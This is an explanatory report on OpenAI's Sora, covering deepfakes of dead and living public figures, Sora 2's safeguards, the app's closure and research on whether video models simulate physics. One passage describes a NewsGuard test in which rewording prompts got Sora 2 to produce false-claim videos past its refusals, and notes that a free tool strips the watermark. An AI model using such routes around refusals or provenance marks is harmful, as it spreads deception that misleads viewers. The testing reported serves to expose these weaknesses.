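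The system did not cover dead people, who can't record a cameo or withdraw permission. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported that OpenAI cracked down only after protests from family estates and an actors' union. In October 2025 OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request, and said that representatives of recently deceased public figures could also ask it to stop videos of them.

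The face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of the television series *Breaking Bad*, appeared in Sora 2 videos soon after the launch, although OpenAI's policy required living people to opt in and he had not. The filters had failed to enforce this rule, whereas the King videos had exposed a gap in the policy itself. Cranston went to his union, SAG-AFTRA. In a joint statement with him and the union that month, OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

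NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested whether Sora 2 would make videos of such claims (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora*). Two analysts took the 20 most recent false claims from the company's database, leaving out six about named officials because Sora 2 was supposed to refuse those. They entered each claim as a plain statement and, if the app refused, tried up to two rewordings. The app made videos for 11 claims on the first attempt and 5 more after rewording, or 16 of 20 in total. These included all five claims that came from Russian influence operations.

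With only 20 claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, which is high even at the low end. To refuse these prompts reliably, OpenAI would have had to check them against the news, since a Coca-Cola spokesperson making an announcement is not objectionable in itself. The Sora 2 system card gives filter scores for sexual content, self-harm, violence, extremism and political persuasion, but has no category for false news. The refusals were also hard to predict. The app declined to show the National Guard pepper-spraying left-wing protesters, although three Sora videos of police doing much the same to Antifa protesters had already drawn millions of views.

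Those three videos still had the watermark, yet many viewers apparently believed them. Even an intact watermark offers limited protection, because viewers have to notice it and know what it means. Rubinson and Chomnalez also found that a free online tool could remove the watermark in about four minutes, leaving a slight blur. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's rules forbid misleading people and that it acts when it detects misuse. The spokesperson also pointed to the watermark, the metadata and the reverse search, but did not answer the question about how easily the watermark could be removed.

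### What the platforms did with the labels

For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a Sora video, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description they had to click to open. Google, which owns YouTube, replied that adoption would take time. OpenAI did not respond. The newspaper also reported that the version of Sora for outside developers added neither a watermark nor credentials.

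A single clip can show that a platform's software discards metadata, but it is weaker evidence of how often platforms label AI content by other means. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI images and videos to five platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. In a second test with more than 200 items, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* found labelling rates of 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about half on YouTube and a third on TikTok. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Most of the platforms had improved, but whether they labelled a file still depended on which tool had made it and even on which device uploaded it.

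OpenAI may also have broken its promise to put both a watermark and C2PA metadata on every Sora 2 video at launch. One user examined downloads with the official Content Credentials checker and a command-line tool, and found metadata only in the files without a watermark, which required the $200-a-month Pro plan. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Post's result, since the reporters may have downloaded their clip in a different way. The user thought the omission fairly harmless because metadata is so easy to delete, but it would have left platforms that did read the metadata with nothing to find in the files most people could download.

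Chatbots were also unreliable at identifying Sora videos. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes another NewsGuard test, in which ChatGPT failed to recognise Sora videos as AI-made 92.5% of the time. Google's Gemini did best, failing 78% of the time.

European Union law now requires some of what OpenAI did voluntarily. Since 2 August 2026, companies whose systems generate video, images, sound or text have had to mark the output in machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Kovalchuk (2026) explains in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes have separate disclosure duties. A ban on intimate deepfakes also took effect on 2 December, iMagazine's *AI Act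 od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported. California has passed a law requiring large platforms to show users any information indicating that AI made or altered a file.

### The closure

On 24 March 2026, less than six months after launching the app, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Sora. It cited the growing demand for computing in a statement quoted in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026). The business case had also weakened. Axios reported that downloads had fallen 45% by January, and industry sources told Field that Sora lagged behind competing models.

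OpenAI did not mention deepfakes as a reason for the closure, and a day earlier it had published a post about strengthening Sora's safeguards. The closure is therefore poor evidence that the company had come to agree with its critics. Gregory told Field that he did not miss the app but was angry that things seemed to change only for business reasons. In his view, six months of Sora 2 had made it normal for people to be unsure whether what they were watching was real, and closing the app would not undo that.

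The closure also ended a deal with Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the arrangement was entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash licence fee. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said the two companies were still talking (Weprin, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Still in Talks With Disney*, 2026).

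OpenAI closed the app in April and was due to close the developer interface in September. It told users to export their videos because it would eventually delete all their Sora data. It did not say whether it would keep the fingerprints that a reverse search presumably needs. If it deletes those too, it will lose its best means of identifying the Sora videos still in circulation.

Sora may yet return as a tool for film-makers. In September 2026, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Katzenberg, the Hollywood executive, was starting an AI video company with Bill Peebles, the former head of Sora. In October, The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to let the start-up take over Sora, adapt it and sell it as software or a service. A summary in Chinese, 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), adds that OpenAI would receive shares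 in the new company. The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which it would need to run Sora independently. By early December there were no reports of a completed deal.

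## Does Sora simulate the world? The experiments from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's claim that video generators could become simulators of the physical world can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the videos look as if they obey physics. A stronger claim is that the model can predict real events, so that given a picture of a ball about to roll off a table, it would show roughly where the ball would land. The strongest is that the model represents cause and effect, so it could also show what would happen if someone tilted the table first. A robot could use such a model to compare actions before choosing one.

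A model can have one of these abilities without the next. A video may look natural even if the ball lands a foot too far to the left. A model trained on many examples of barometers falling before storms might forecast storms well, yet still predict rain when someone pushes the needle down by hand.

Older research on world models mostly used the term in its strongest sense. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) explains that an agent could try out actions in such a model before taking them in the real world.

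### Can a model learn physics by watching?

The case for optimism is that predicting how a video continues is hard without some knowledge of how objects move, fall and collide. Language models learned grammar just from predicting text, so video models might learn mechanics from predicting video. Sora's task was slightly different, since it learned to remove noise from whole clips, but the same argument applies. To clean up a noisy frame of a falling ball, the network needs a good estimate of where the ball should be.

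*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two main replies alongside the case for optimism. The first is that a child can push a toy and see what changes, but a model trained on recordings can't intervene, so it may be unable to separate causes from correlations. The second is that a model with enough footage to imitate could produce realistic video by reproducing common patterns, without learning the rules behind them.

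Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related objection within days of Sora's preview in February 2024. He argued that a generator only has to produce one of many plausible videos, while a system that predicts how a real scene continues, especially after a particular action, has far fewer acceptable answers. His alternative, V-JEPA, learns abstract representations by predicting the missing parts of a video, according to *A Survey* (2025). It does not generate pixels. In a 2024 essay, *Are Video Generation Models World Simulators?*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière doubted that Sora runs a step-by-step simulation as a physics engine does, but thought it might still represent some properties of a scene internally.

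The point about passive watching seems weaker than it first sounds, at least for everyday mechanics. Videos are full of people pushing, dropping and pouring things, so a model's training data includes plenty of interventions even if the model makes none. The worry about shortcuts is more serious, and researchers can test it with situations where the familiar pattern differs from the correct physics.

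### Balls, squares and a missing range of speeds

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues ran such a test on models they trained themselves. They followed Sora's general design but trained on simple two-dimensional simulations instead of web video, so they knew exactly what the training data contained and what should happen next in each video.

In the first set of experiments, a ball rolled at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball flew in a curve under gravity. The model received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. Kang and colleagues measured the speed of each ball in the generated video and compared it with its speed in the simulator.

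The best model was nearly perfect on speeds and sizes within the training range. Its average error for the rolling ball was 0.012, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method gave on a correct video. Outside the range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce it. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. The largest model did no better outside the range.

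The mistakes suggest that the models were copying the nearest example:

- Some models trained only on slow and fast balls. Shown a ball of medium speed, they tended to speed it up or slow it down towards a speed they knew, although nothing had touched it.
- Another model trained on fast balls moving in both directions. Shown a slow ball, it sometimes made the ball turn round.
- When the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares, a red square turned into a ball and a blue ball into a square. This happened in all 1,400 tests.

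The results were much better for new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight types of object, four at a time, which allows 70 combinations, and held back ten for testing. After training on six combinations, the largest model produced physically implausible videos in 67% of the tests. With 30 combinations the figure was 18%, and with 60 it was 10%. A smaller model trained on the same 60 did so in 24%, so model size mattered too.

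The experiments partly support OpenAI's bet on scale. Most requests to a video generator are for new combinations of familiar things, and more varied data and bigger models clearly helped with those. But the experiments are evidence against the idea that scale alone produces general physical laws. They don't show how far this applies to Sora, which was almost certainly much larger and trained on far more varied footage, so fewer situations would have been outside the range of its training data. Someone had to test Sora itself on real events to find out how well it could predict them.

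### Sora against 66 filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, did this with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 small experiments covering solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of falling dominoes. In another, a kettlebell or a sheet of paper drops onto a pillow. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos.

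The first three seconds set the scene, and the model has to generate the other five. Some models could use the whole opening as input, but Sora accepted only its last frame. Each model also got a written description of the scene that did not reveal the outcome. That matters because, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* points out, an apple in a generated video may fall only because the prompt described the fall.

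Three of the four measures compare movement. A program marks every pixel that changes noticeably from frame to frame in the real and the generated video. It then divides the area where both videos show movement by the area where either does. If each video has movement in 100 pixels and 50 of them coincide, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. The fourth measure is the average squared difference between the two videos' pixel values, so a lower score is better.

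Even two real takes of an experiment never match exactly, so Motamed and colleagues set the agreement between the takes at 100.

| Measure | What it compares | Sora | Second real take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial overlap | Where things moved | 0.138 | 0.678 |
| Spatiotemporal overlap | Where and when | 0.047 | 0.535 |
| Weighted spatial overlap | Where and how much | 0.063 | 0.577 |
| Pixel error | How the frames looked | 0.030 | 0.002 |

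The final score is the average of the three overlap ratios, minus the extra pixel error:

⅓ × (0.138/0.678 + 0.047/0.535 + 0.063/0.577) − (0.030 − 0.002) ≈ 0.134 − 0.028 = 0.106

That is 10.6 out of 100. The published score is 10.0, and rounding in the table explains only about 0.2 of the difference, so the original calculation must have differed in some detail. Sora came last of the eight entries with either score. A version of Google's VideoPoet that was given the full three seconds came first, with 29.5.

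Sora had a harder task than that version of VideoPoet because it started from a single frame, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. But it also came last among the six entries that started from one frame, behind Runway Gen 3 at 22.8 and Pika 1.0 at 13.0.

Motamed and colleagues then tested how realistic the videos looked. They showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that can analyse video, a real and a generated clip of the same experiment and asked which was generated. Sora had made the worst predictions, but its videos were the hardest for Gemini to tell from real ones. Gemini was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 74.8% of the time for Runway's model, the next most convincing.

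Motamed and colleagues concluded that realism and physical understanding are unrelated, which is a little too strong. With eight entries, a correlation must be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Sora's result does show that a model can produce realistic videos with little physical understanding.

Sora's videos fooled people less often than they fooled Gemini. In the conference version of the paper, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) added a small study in which five doctoral students compared slightly blurred clips from 25 of the experiments and chose the more physically plausible. None of Sora's 25 clips beat the real one, and Sora lost 19 to 6 against the best version of VideoPoet. The students judged plausibility while Gemini looked for the fake, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the students' choices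 suggest that Sora's low score was not just a product of the scoring formula.

Sora probably lost some points because it often cut to a new shot although the prompt asked for a fixed camera. A cut changes almost every pixel at once, which the program counts as movement everywhere. Motamed and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had trained Sora to make artistic videos, and they expected a future version that kept the camera still to score substantially higher. Cutting between shots is weak evidence about whether a model can predict how dominoes fall.

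### Sora 2 and the audit of the benchmark

When OpenAI launched Sora 2, it said the new model was better at obeying the laws of physics. In its example of a missed basketball shot, older models might move the ball into the hoop to satisfy the prompt, but in Sora 2 the ball would bounce off the backboard.

In June 2026, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues published *Physics-IQ Verified*, in which they audited the benchmark and tested Sora 2 on it. Two of the original researchers advised them. Of the 198 videos used for scoring, 69 had unclear or incorrect descriptions, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment, such as the tool that released a falling object. The team removed the stray movement and rewrote the prompts. The new prompts described a "static locked-off single-shot" instead of telling models not to move the camera, because generators often handle negative instructions badly.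 The team also changed the scoring formula so that every video and every measure counts equally.

The new prompts alone doubled Sora 2's score under the old formula, from 12.7 to 25.3, mostly by reducing unwanted camera movement. This supports the earlier suspicion about Sora's cuts. With all the corrections, Sora 2 scored 26.5 and ranked fifth of six models. Grok Imagine Video led with 34.8. P-Video came last with 25.3, too close to Sora 2 for their order to mean much.

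The appendix complicates this ranking. Rädsch and colleagues had also tested Sora 2 in October 2025, soon after its launch, and again that December:

| Model and date of test | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, reported January 2025 | 10.0 | – |
| Sora 2, October 2025 | 42.8 | – |
| Sora 2, December 2025 | 13.5 | 24.7 |
| Sora 2, April 2026 | 12.7 | 25.3 |

All these scores use the old formula. In October, Sora 2 scored more than four times as high as Sora had, and higher than any of the six models in the later comparison. By December, its score had fallen by about two-thirds. The October figure comes from a single run, but repeated runs in April differed by only about a point, so chance can't explain the fall.

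Rädsch and colleagues don't explain the change either. The pixel error rose about eightfold, which could happen if the model had started moving the camera or cutting between shots. OpenAI could also have changed the model or the way it processed prompts. The October result is still good evidence for OpenAI's claim of better physics at launch, and the ranking of fifth out of six describes the service customers were getting six months later.

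Other models have since done better. In September 2026, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) introduced a model that scored 45.5 on the corrected benchmark, the highest of 17 models. The best closed model, MiniMax H3 Max, scored 36.2. The top model started as an existing video model that scored 37.9, and its developers trained it on 20,000 hours of video, half of it chosen to show physical events. Training with ordinary captions raised the score to 43.9, and captions that described contacts, materials and changes of state added the last 1.6 points. Most of the gain came without the special captions, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that varied examples matter. Even so, the top model scored less than half of what a perfect match with the second takes would earn.

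The highest score that Rädsch and colleagues cite under the old formula is 62.6, from a system that used a newer version of V-JEPA to guide a video generator. This gives some support to LeCun's view that abstract prediction helps, although the system still needed a generator to make the video.

### Why a video can be plausible and still wrong

Video models look much better on tests that ask only whether anything impossible happens. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldModelBench*, gave 14 models 350 prompts and had 65 people check the results for five kinds of error:

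- an object moves without a force acting on it;
- a solid object deforms or changes size;
- a liquid flows unnaturally;
- objects pass through each other;
- something floats when it should fall.

A video gets one point for each error it avoids. Kling had the highest overall average, 4.59 out of 5, and the lowest was 3.61. Sora was not tested. Runway's model averaged 4.27, or 85% of the maximum, whereas Runway Gen 3 had scored 22.8 on Physics-IQ.

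These results are compatible. Suppose the prompt shows a ball at the top of a ramp with a cup at the bottom. A video in which the ball rolls down, misses the cup and stops on the table breaks none of the five rules in *WorldModelBench*. If the real ball knocked the cup over, the same video would lose points on Physics-IQ because it has movement in the wrong places. A video in which nothing moves could also get full marks for physics in *WorldModelBench*, though it would lose points for ignoring the instruction. A high *WorldModelBench* physics score is therefore evidence that a model's videos are plausible, but little evidence that the model can predict what will happen.

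Physics-IQ can instead underrate a model. A single frame may have several physically correct continuations, because it doesn't show whether a ball is rolling quickly or slowly. The benchmark has a recording of only one, so a model that generates another loses points. The second takes only partly correct for this, because the experimenters repeated the same setup at the same speed. A low score therefore shows that a model failed to predict the recorded event, but not necessarily that it lacks the relevant physics.

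The same gap appears in Sora 2's results. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, includes the PBench test, in which an AI model answers questions about the physical behaviour in each video. Sora 2's videos scored 0.841 out of 1 on this part of the test.

### From watching to acting

By late 2025 some researchers were making a broader case for video models. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Veo 3 on tasks it had not been specifically trained for, such as outlining objects or finding a way through a maze, by having it generate a video of the solution. Three of them had also worked on Physics-IQ, so the debate did not divide neatly into believers and sceptics. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) gives a more physical example, a Veo 3 clip of a basketball bouncing down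 a staircase with believable changes of speed and shape. The maze is more interesting, because a model could make a good basketball clip largely by imitating footage of bouncing balls.

Robotics needs models that can predict the effects of different actions, which neither example demonstrates. Qwen-RobotWorld takes a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the red cup", and generates a video of a robot doing it. Its developers propose using such videos to train robots, to test robot software cheaply and to guide planning. On EWMBench, a small test with 21 robot scenes, it came first of 11 models and Sora 2 came third, ahead of every other general-purpose generator. Sora 2 scored 0.95 on whether the actions made logical sense. On one measure of how closely the movement followed the correct path, which matters a great deal when a robot has to grip a cup, it scored only 0.28, compared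 with 0.67 for Qwen-RobotWorld.

A second version of StrucPhysVideo comes closer to a causal model. Its input is the first camera image and a list of commands that specify where each hand of a two-armed robot should go, how it should turn and whether it should grip. Sora generated a whole clip at once, but this model generates short segments in order, using only the commands up to that point. If the commands change, the video should change with them. On 5,000 clips, it scored 0.833 out of 1 for matching the real path of the robot's gripper, compared with 0.791 for an earlier model, DreamDojo.

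The survey *World Models* (2026) leaves open whether a model can ever learn enough from passively recorded video or needs to interact with things. The robot models suggest a mixed answer. StrucPhysVideo learned how scenes look and move mostly from ordinary video, then learned what each command does from recordings of robots paired with their commands. But its test clips came from the same family of robot recordings as its training data, and Kang and colleagues' models were nearly perfect in familiar conditions too. A harder test would use commands unlike any in the recordings and compare the generated video with what the robot then does.
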